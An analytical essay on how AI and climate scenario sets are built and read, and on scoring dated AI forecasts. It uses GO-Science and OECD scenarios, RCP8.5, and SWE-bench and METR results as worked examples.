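Regret is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest policy for the same future. If progress takes off, waiting costs £20 billion and the large programme costs £9 billion, so waiting has a regret of £11 billion. Starting small is never the cheapest policy, but its regret is never more than £3 billion. It is robust in that sense, and identifying it doesn't require probabilities.

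People who disagree about the future may therefore be able to agree on a plan. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that methods like this can repair conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. In the example, someone who expects a slowdown and someone who expects a take-off could both accept starting small. They would have to trust the trigger, though, because if AI displaced most of the workers within a few weeks, the expansion would come too late and the true cost would be well above 12.

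### From 32 futures to five

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose its scenarios before anyone had a plan to test against them. It built the first set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit the UK held in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

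Each of the five uncertainties had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The eight futures that lost the vote had already passed the plausibility test, so nobody had rejected them for being unlikely. Voting for diversity can even favor less likely futures. Suppose six of the 13 futures were near copies of one another with a 12% chance each, and the other seven had a 4% chance each. A varied set of five might contain one of the six and four of the seven, with a combined chance of 28%, while the five most likely futures would have a combined chance of 60%. CFG also says that it picked its scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking. This is a good way to choose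 scenarios for testing a plan, because five near copies would all test it in nearly the same way.

The 2026 edition keeps the method and adds worker displacement as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. GO-Science warns that the five scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and says their likelihoods are outside the scope of the work.

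Both editions also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. Every scenario in the first edition therefore assumes that the government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science itself calls implausible. That assumption is sensible for testing policies but would be a serious flaw in a forecast.

### Likelihoods in the findings

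The key findings of the 2026 edition again include judgments of likelihood. AI capabilities "will" continue to increase, and systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. The market for the most advanced AI is "expected" to stay highly concentrated, and AI "could" displace many workers. These words form a rough scale, although the Government Office for Science says not to interpret the findings as predictions. The edition's glossary doesn't define "likely", which would mean 55% to 75% on the British intelligence yardstick.

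The findings also suggest that some scenarios are less likely than others. GO-Science expects the market to stay concentrated, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced systems. If "expected" means more likely than not, Open Frontier has less than an even chance. GO-Science also expects AI to become the main source of British productivity growth, but in Slow Burn AI gives the economy only a minimal lift. Both could be true if productivity hardly grew for any other reason. Still, readers can infer that GO-Science doubts at least one of its five scenarios, but not how much or on what evidence.

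Users of the scenarios add their own weights. In a GO-Science case study, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its strategies. The department took high AI capability as given because it thought the real question was how the UK would deploy advanced AI. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both futures in which progress slows.

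For that exercise, the department in effect gave a slowdown zero weight. It may have had good reasons, since advanced AI probably puts more strain on existing policy. But a plan to replace hospital staff with AI systems could pass all three tests and then fail in Slow Burn if the systems never became reliable enough. In that scenario, public opposition also deters some uses of AI in healthcare, which a health department might want to prepare for.

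### Four trajectories and nine experts

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for the OECD's four scenarios (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) because they thought the future was too uncertain. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four.

They did interview nine experts, mostly computer scientists, and asked what peak performance they expected AI to reach reliably by 2030. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, "slows" and "continues", but all the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress.

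The interviews don't show that the two outer scenarios are unlikely, because an expert who gave acceleration a 45% chance could still say they expect a lower level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the four scenarios and adds a historical parallel to each. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, and the parallel for a slowdown is antibiotic discovery after the 1960s. Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades, illustrate continued progress, and DNA sequencing illustrates acceleration. These parallels show that each kind of path has occurred at least once, but not how often, and giving one example of each can make the four seem equally common. A base rate would require counting how many fast-moving technologies followed each path.

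The same chapter reports little expert consensus on which path is most likely. It also describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Neither figure is the probability of the "accelerates" scenario, because that scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, not how fast it improved over any two years.

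The British, OECD and Safety Report scenarios cover similar ground, but the three teams did not reach them independently. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio as one of their nine experts and discussed the OECD paper with the Safety Report's writing team. Hobbs later advised GO-Science on its 2026 edition.

### Emissions scenarios without odds

Climate researchers had the same argument 25 years earlier. In 2000 the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, written by a team led by Nebojša Nakićenović. It contains 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped into four families. None includes new climate policies, and none was assigned a probability. A year later, the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Readers couldn't tell from this range how likely warming of 5.8°C was.

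In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to publishing scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need some idea of the odds to judge how serious a threat is, and that if the experts who know the scenarios best don't provide any, less-informed users will make up their own.

Arnulf Grübler and Nakićenović (2001) replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The 21st century happens only once, and its emissions depend on a long chain of social choices. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that probabilities for such choices would be expert opinion presented as science.

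The point about repeated experiments doesn't apply to Schneider's request, because he was asking for degrees of belief, like those forecasters give for elections. The point about choices is better, because a government's emissions depend partly on what it does after reading the scenarios, so publishing a probability may change it. Experts could avoid part of this problem by giving conditional probabilities, such as the chance of very high emissions if governments adopt no new policies.

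Schneider's warning came true almost at once. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper (2001), in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C for the same period by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely. They stated this assumption openly, but the IPCC had given no reason to believe it.

### A worst case called business as usual

The next set of climate scenarios, from 2011, had four pathways, each leading to a different amount of extra heating by 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, named after its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre. Its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Its developers warned against using it as the no-policy baseline for the other three pathways. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", implying that it would happen unless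 governments did more.

In *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) criticised the habit of treating RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate pathway, as business as usual. RCP8.5 leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100 and requires a fivefold increase in coal use, while the policies in force in 2020 pointed to about 3°C. They asked researchers to keep the pathway but label it an unlikely worst case, and to study more plausible pathways beside it.

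Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues (2020) answered in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO₂ Emissions* that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how Schwalm's team had counted emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Fifteen years of emissions is a weak test, because pathways that end far apart in 2100 start close together. A stronger defence of RCP8.5 is that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could raise carbon dioxide to similar levels even if human emissions are lower.

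Experts who did give odds disagreed widely. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018) estimated a greater than 35% chance that carbon dioxide concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. Two years later, Hausfather and Peters considered emissions that high very unlikely. Grübler and Nakićenović could fairly have cited this disagreement to support their position.

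In 2021 the IPCC again attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but said that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5's was considered low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of seven scenarios for the next round of climate models, also without probabilities. The highest emissions in this set are lower than the highest in the older one. The researchers call the older high emissions implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Jim Skea's remark about the older range reflects the same judgement.

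RCP8.5 may still have been plausible in 2011. Solar power became much cheaper afterwards, partly because of government support, the kind of social choice Grübler and Nakićenović had in mind. But Schneider was right about what users would do. Even a plain label such as "unlikely worst case" might have prevented much of the confusion without requiring a choice between 2% and 10%.

### How readers turn a set into a ranking

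RCP8.5 is the best-documented case of readers mistaking a stress test for a prediction, and they could easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. GO-Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its first edition, because officials learn little from testing a policy where nothing goes wrong. A reader who took the set as a forecast would conclude that AI is bound to cause serious trouble by 2030. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, which would reinforce that impression. The 2026 edition adds Augmented Growth, with an economic boom and many new jobs, to give a more balanced picture. This editorial decision, rather than an improvement in the outlook, raised the share of hopeful futures from none to one in five.

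Readers may also take the middle scenario for the most likely one. The evidence for this comes mainly from scenario designers, who worried about it enough to plan around it. The IPCC's team chose four families in 2000 because an even number has no middle, and the planners of the 2011 pathways also wanted an even number. The OECD's four trajectories have no middle either. GO-Science sorts its five scenarios into three groups, with continued progress in the centre. Charts can also create a middle. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains CFG's full stories, plots its scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, and cautions that the positions are only approximate. The middle scenario may still be the most likely. Economists rated moderate progress as more likely than slow or rapid progress, but that result comes from asking them, not from the scenario's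 position in the list.

Actual outcomes can fall outside a set of scenarios, even though the outer ones can look like limits. In *Global and Regional Drivers of Accelerating CO₂ Emissions*, Michael Raupach and colleagues (2007) found that emissions had grown by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios. Within a few years of the scenarios' publication, emissions growth was outside their range, at least for a while.

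The two official AI scenario sets disagree on how little AI might improve. In the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) set, even the lowest capability score means AI "substantially more capable" than today's. In the OECD set, Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau at roughly the current level plausible. Their evidence ended in October 2025, and AI improved in the eight months before GO-Science published, which may explain part of the difference, but progress could still stall. A department that treated GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario as the worst case for AI capability would have no plan for a plateau. GO-Science says that its extremes are not absolute minimums or maximums, and the OECD team says that its scenarios don't cover every plausible future.

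Equal space on the page can suggest equal odds. Earlier experiments showed that people asked to divide probability among a list of outcomes lean towards equal shares, and Wigley and Raper used equal shares on purpose. Applied to AI, the practice gives a different answer for each way of dividing the list:

| Set | Scenarios with the fastest progress or highest capability | Chance if all entries are equal |
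|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first edition | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| GO-Science, 2026, by scenario | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GO-Science, 2026, by trajectory | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| OECD | 1 of 4 | 25% |

If the share of scenarios featuring the most capable AI were read as its probability, that probability would have fallen from 40% to 20% between the first edition and the second, a period in which GO-Science says AI capabilities "advanced dramatically". The definition of the top score also changed, but the fall comes only from how many scenarios the authors chose to write about such AI.

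Warnings probably help a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, states that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely or severe. But the IPCC's table of definitions hardly changed how people understood its probability words, so a disclaimer in an introduction may do little for a reader who skips to a dramatic scenario.

### Whether a plan can do without odds

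A critic of scenario planning can argue that any decision implies probabilities, even if nobody states them. The table of retraining policies supports this argument. For a government that wants the lowest expected cost, the large programme can be the best choice only if the chance of a slowdown is below 37.5%, and waiting can be the best choice only if that chance is above two thirds.

Advocates of robust planning reply that planners rarely need the exact odds. If the probability of a slowdown is between 37.5% and two thirds, starting small has the lowest expected cost, however the remaining probability is divided between continued progress and take-off. Somebody who puts a slowdown at 40% and somebody who puts it at 65% should therefore choose the same policy. They only have to settle whether the probability is within that range, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

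Governments can make some choices without judging which scenario is most likely. GO-Science lists skills training, measures against biased AI and stronger international collaboration as "low regret" because they look useful in all its scenarios. It treats access to powerful open-source models as a trade-off. In the Open Frontier scenario, widely available models bring both broad economic opportunity and widespread malicious use, so a government deciding how open to be has to decide how much weight to give each effect.

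Robustness also depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose an adviser adds a crash, in which AI wipes out most office jobs in a month. Waiting would cost 60, the large programme 15 and starting small 40. The largest regret for starting small would rise from 3 to 25, while for the large programme it would stay at 6. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret would now switch to the large programme, even if the crash had a one-in-a-million chance. That rule considers every future in the table regardless of its probability and ignores all others, so experts who vote to cut 13 futures to five are setting crude weights.

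Running thousands of futures instead of five makes the result depend less on such a vote, although someone still has to choose the range for each unknown. It also shows planners where a probability would matter. If the economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress apply to the first three futures, starting small has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of a crash is below about 4%. The government could then ask forecasters only whether the chance of a crash is above or below 4%.

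## Checking a tiered list against events

A government that asks forecasters whether the chance of a crash is above or below 4% will want to know how well their earlier probabilities matched events. Readers can check a tiered list in the same way if each tier has a numerical probability range and each item has a date and a criterion for deciding whether it happened.

Here is item B from the invented list, "AI does most software engineering by 2030", rewritten in that form:

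- **Tier:** likely, meaning 60% to 80%. For scoring, it counts as 70%.
- **Claim:** AI writes more than half of the code changes that the ten largest American software companies put into use during 2030.
- **Rule:** a change counts as AI's work if no person edited the code before release, even if a person approved it.
- **Evidence:** an independent auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 changes and reports by 30 June 2031.
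- **If nobody carries out the audit:** the item is void and counts neither for nor against the author.

This version is narrower than B. Engineers also decide what to build and work out why something broke, so AI could write most of the changes while people still did most of the engineering. The author could add an item about working hours, or accept the gap and point it out. The last line is needed because measures do break down.

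### The price of a failed near-certainty

Readers can grade a forecast with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, or with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Suppose a "near-certain" tier runs from 95% to 99% and counts as 97%. If one of its claims fails, the author's scores are

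Brier: (0.97 − 0)² ≈ 0.94

logarithmic: −ln(0.03) ≈ 3.5.

The table compares this with more cautious forecasts.

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Giving a claim 97% instead of 90% improves the score slightly if the claim comes true and worsens it much more if the claim fails. One failure cancels the gain from about 14 successes on the Brier score and about 16 on the logarithmic score. The higher figure therefore improves the overall score only if more than about 94% of such claims come true.

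The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A failed claim at 99.9% gets a Brier penalty of almost 1, hardly more than at 97%, but a logarithmic penalty of 6.9, about twice the penalty at 97%. The logarithmic score therefore makes careless use of "near-certain" easier to detect, although one bad item can outweigh the rest of the list. Because some questions are easier than others, neither score means much unless readers can compare it with the score for a rival's forecasts on the same items, or at least with the score from giving everything 50%.

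### How many items a test needs

A single failure can't show that a 97% tier is wrong, and a run of successes may not be enough to confirm it. The table gives the chance that a tier has no failures, assuming its items are independent.

| Items | True rate 97% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 30 | 40% | 4% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.003% |

Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence for a 97% tier, since a tier with a true rate of 90% would manage that about a third of the time. Thirty out of thirty is much better evidence. But a true 97% tier still has a 60% chance of at least one failure in 30, so readers shouldn't demand a perfect record. With 100 items, they could reject the tier if seven or more fail. That rule would wrongly reject a true 97% tier about 3% of the time and correctly reject a 90% tier about 88% of the time.

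All of this assumes independence, and AI outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each of 30 items has a 97% chance if AI progress continues and a 62% chance if it stalls. An author who is sure that progress will continue calls them all near-certain. If there is in fact a 20% chance of a stall, the true rate is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%.

If its 30 items were independent, a 90% tier would have a perfect record only 4% of the time. Here it has one 32% of the time, because the items mostly test whether progress stalls. Progress probably continues, and then nearly all of them come true. If the author is right that a stall can't happen, the figure is 40%, so a perfect record barely helps to tell whether a stall was possible.

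A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. For estimating a tier's success rate, n items with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 items are worth 4.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. An author would learn more from a few items that depend on different things, such as a court ruling, a chip shortage and a mathematical proof.

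A tier of remote futures is even harder to test. Suppose it holds five independent items, each with a 1% chance of happening by 2050. The chance that none of them happens is 95%, and it would be almost 100% if the true chances were one in a million. Readers in 2050 would therefore probably still not know whether 1% had been reasonable, and the decisions that depended on it would have been made long before. Accuracy on short-run forecasts is a poor substitute, since in the 2022 tournament it was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

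### Thirty-four predictions with dates

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) comes close to the required form. It lists 34 predictions, each with a probability and nearly all with an explicit deadline. Richard Ren and Adam Khoja both work at CAIS, an organisation that does much of its research on AI benchmarks. Ren published the list in his newsletter, Collision, on 30 December 2025, and Khoja cross-posted it to his own.

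The probabilities range from 40% to 90%, so the list has no tier for near-certain or very unlikely predictions. They add up to 24.4, so if Ren and Khoja are well calibrated, that many predictions should come true on average. The actual number could easily be far from that because the questions are, as they acknowledge, "quite correlated". If AI progress stalled next year, for example, most of the predictions would probably fail.

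These are the four with the earliest deadlines, as they stood on 7 October 2026:

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores over 90% on SWE-bench Verified | End of August 2026 | 85% | True as worded |
| AI clearly outperforms most trained people, working without AI, at forecasting geopolitical events | End of November 2026 | 60% | Not due |
| AI can tell very reliably from video whether a chess player broke the rule that a touched piece must move | End of 2026 | 40% | Not due |
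| AI agents can do software tasks that take people eight hours or more, at least half the time | End of March 2027 | 90% | True early |

Only the SWE-bench deadline has passed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. An AI system gets the project's code and a description of the problem. Automated tests that the system can't see then check its solution. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for its model Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five attempts. In June, it reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

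The prediction came true almost five months early. Because Ren and Khoja gave it 85%, their penalty is 0.02 on the Brier score and 0.16 on the logarithmic score. If it had failed, the penalties would have been 0.72 and 1.9. One success is hardly any evidence about their calibration, because if the right probability had been 50%, the prediction would still have come true half the time.

### When the measuring stick is bent

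In February 2026, between the prediction and its deadline, OpenAI abandoned the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

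Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions. For example, one test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another case, the tests check fixes for three separate faults, but the description covers only one.

Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If no system could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is below the 90% in the prediction. A score of 93.9% means about 470 passes, so at least 51 or so must come from the faulty problems.

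A model can pass a faulty test by remembering the answer or by guessing what the test requires, such as an obvious function name. The problems come from public code that companies use to train their models, and OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but that was missing from the description, and correctly placed it in a later version of the software.

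Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview shows some signs of memorisation but denies that this explains the model's improvement. The company used another AI model to compare each solution with the official one and estimate the chance that it had been memorised. Removing the suspicious problems narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's previous model by at most 3.5 percentage points, and Mythos Preview's success rate stayed roughly stable. The filter checks mainly for copied code and comments, so it might miss a solution in which the model had memorised one required name and written the rest itself. Anthropic was also checking its own product, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) pointed out in April that nobody had independently verified the scores.

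Estimates of the benchmark's error rate differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once put it at 5% to 10% and described it as "relatively low". Even at that rate, a system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored only 90% to 95%, so a threshold of 90% was already at the edge of what the test could measure. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

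The prediction is also ambiguous about who has to run the test, on which problems, and with what supporting software. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems, so a model that scores 91% on those could score as low as 88% on the full set. Mythos Preview's score is for all 500, so this doesn't affect it. It is also unclear whether an unreleased model counts, as Mythos Preview was in April, although other items on the same list explicitly include unreleased models.

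Grading the prediction as true still seems right. Ren and Khoja set a threshold in advance, and three models cleared it comfortably. Voiding the item now, because of faults that made a high score harder to reach honestly, would mean adding a rule after seeing the result. But the item belongs to a group of predictions headed "Little slowdown, no 'wall'", and it is weaker evidence for that broader claim than it seemed in December.

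SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that OpenAI now recommends, provides better evidence. OpenAI found memorised answers in it too, but fewer, and no model could reproduce a complete official solution. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on it, compared with 53.4% for the company's previous model. Such a large improvement on a less compromised test makes it unlikely that the models passed 90% through memorisation alone.

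A high SWE-bench score doesn't show that a model can do an engineer's job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, and they would have rejected many of them. An author who used SWE-bench to settle item B could declare that AI does most software engineering when much of its work still isn't good enough to use.

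Abandoning SWE-bench Verified could have caused more confusion than its faults did. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark six months before the deadline and urged other companies to stop too. Anthropic's June table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had also stopped, the prediction might have failed or remained unsettled for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. In case a measure is discontinued, a resolution criterion should name a replacement or say that the item is void.

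### A ruler that is too short

The eight-hour prediction uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. That is at least twice the threshold, which leaves enough room for error to settle the question.

METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. This is a problem for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members forecast in spring 2026 where the measure would stand at the end of the year. A result of "at least 16 hours" would settle whether the measure had passed eight hours, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 60. Unless METR adds longer tasks in time, the forecasts of the panel's most optimistic members may be impossible to score.

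The other two early predictions will depend more on judgement. The forecasting item would come true if AI beat superforecasters working without AI, or if it achieved a lower Brier score than a platform such as Metaculus on a "representative set of questions". Somebody has to decide which questions are representative. Ren and Khoja add that the newsletter AI Snake Oil's prediction that this won't happen for at least a decade is on track to be wrong. Success by November would refute that prediction, but confirming it would take nine more years without a success. The chess item requires members of the public or expert testers to have had ample opportunity to look for mistakes, so it could fail because nobody built a system and opened it to testing.

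The prediction at the far end of the list is an 80% chance that, by 2060, historians will agree that humanity faced a greater than 33% probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2055. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 95% of the people alive in 2025. Historians' judgment of a past probability will settle the prediction, and those historians may be AIs if AIs have become the accepted authorities. This is an ingenious way to set a date for answering an unsettled question, but nobody can use the result to judge the list for decades.

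### How a list avoids being wrong

A prediction with a deadline can come true at any time before the deadline, but it can fail only once the deadline passes. Suppose an author gives 20 items a 50% chance each of happening by the end of 2030, and ten of them happen at an even pace over four years. After two years, five have come true and none has failed. Counting only the settled items would give a 100% success rate for a tier that the author expected to be right half the time.

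The eight-hour prediction should therefore stay out of any count until its deadline. On 1 April 2027, all four early items will be due, and a grader can fairly count them together. As of 7 October 2026, one prediction on Ren and Khoja's list has come due, and it was correct.

An item without a date can never be proved wrong. However many years pass without a cure, "AI will cure most cancers" could still come true later. An author may have a good reason to leave out the date, such as being confident about the direction of research but unsure of its speed. Probabilities for several dates would express that better, for instance 10% by 2035, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By 2035, the first of these would provide some evidence for or against the author's forecast.

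The wording of a forecast's date can decide whether it counts as correct. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but, as Astral Codex Ten notes in a friendly review, it did so in late 2022. The forecast would be right if worded "by the end of 2024" and wrong if worded "in 2024". A story doesn't settle which wording applies, so whoever grades it has to choose.

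An author can also change the list. Imagine an item that stands at 90% for 22 months and drops to 40% two months before its deadline, after which it fails. The change may have been an honest response to new evidence. But a reader who sees only the final version will work out a Brier score of 0.16, when the forecast had stood at a level worth 0.81 for nearly two years. Averaging over the whole period gives

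(22 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16) / 24 ≈ 0.76.

To calculate that, readers need a public record of every item's original wording, probability and date, and of when and why each one changed. The record has to include deleted items, since an author could otherwise improve a tier's results by removing whatever looked likely to fail. Somebody other than the author should keep a copy. Compilations such as jessicata's help by collecting predictions somewhere the forecasters don't control.

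Ren and Khoja use footnotes to mark the Manifold questions in which they changed the year or clarified the wording, so readers can see that Manifold's odds may be for a different question. They also ask people who disagree to publish their own predictions for comparison.

A record of changes would show patterns that a single version of the list cannot. Items might tend to leave the "near-certain" tier shortly before they fall due, or deadlines might move back a year every year. Occasional revisions in either direction suggest that the author is paying attention, but a long run in the same direction suggests a bias. A forecaster who expects to lower a probability next month should lower it today.
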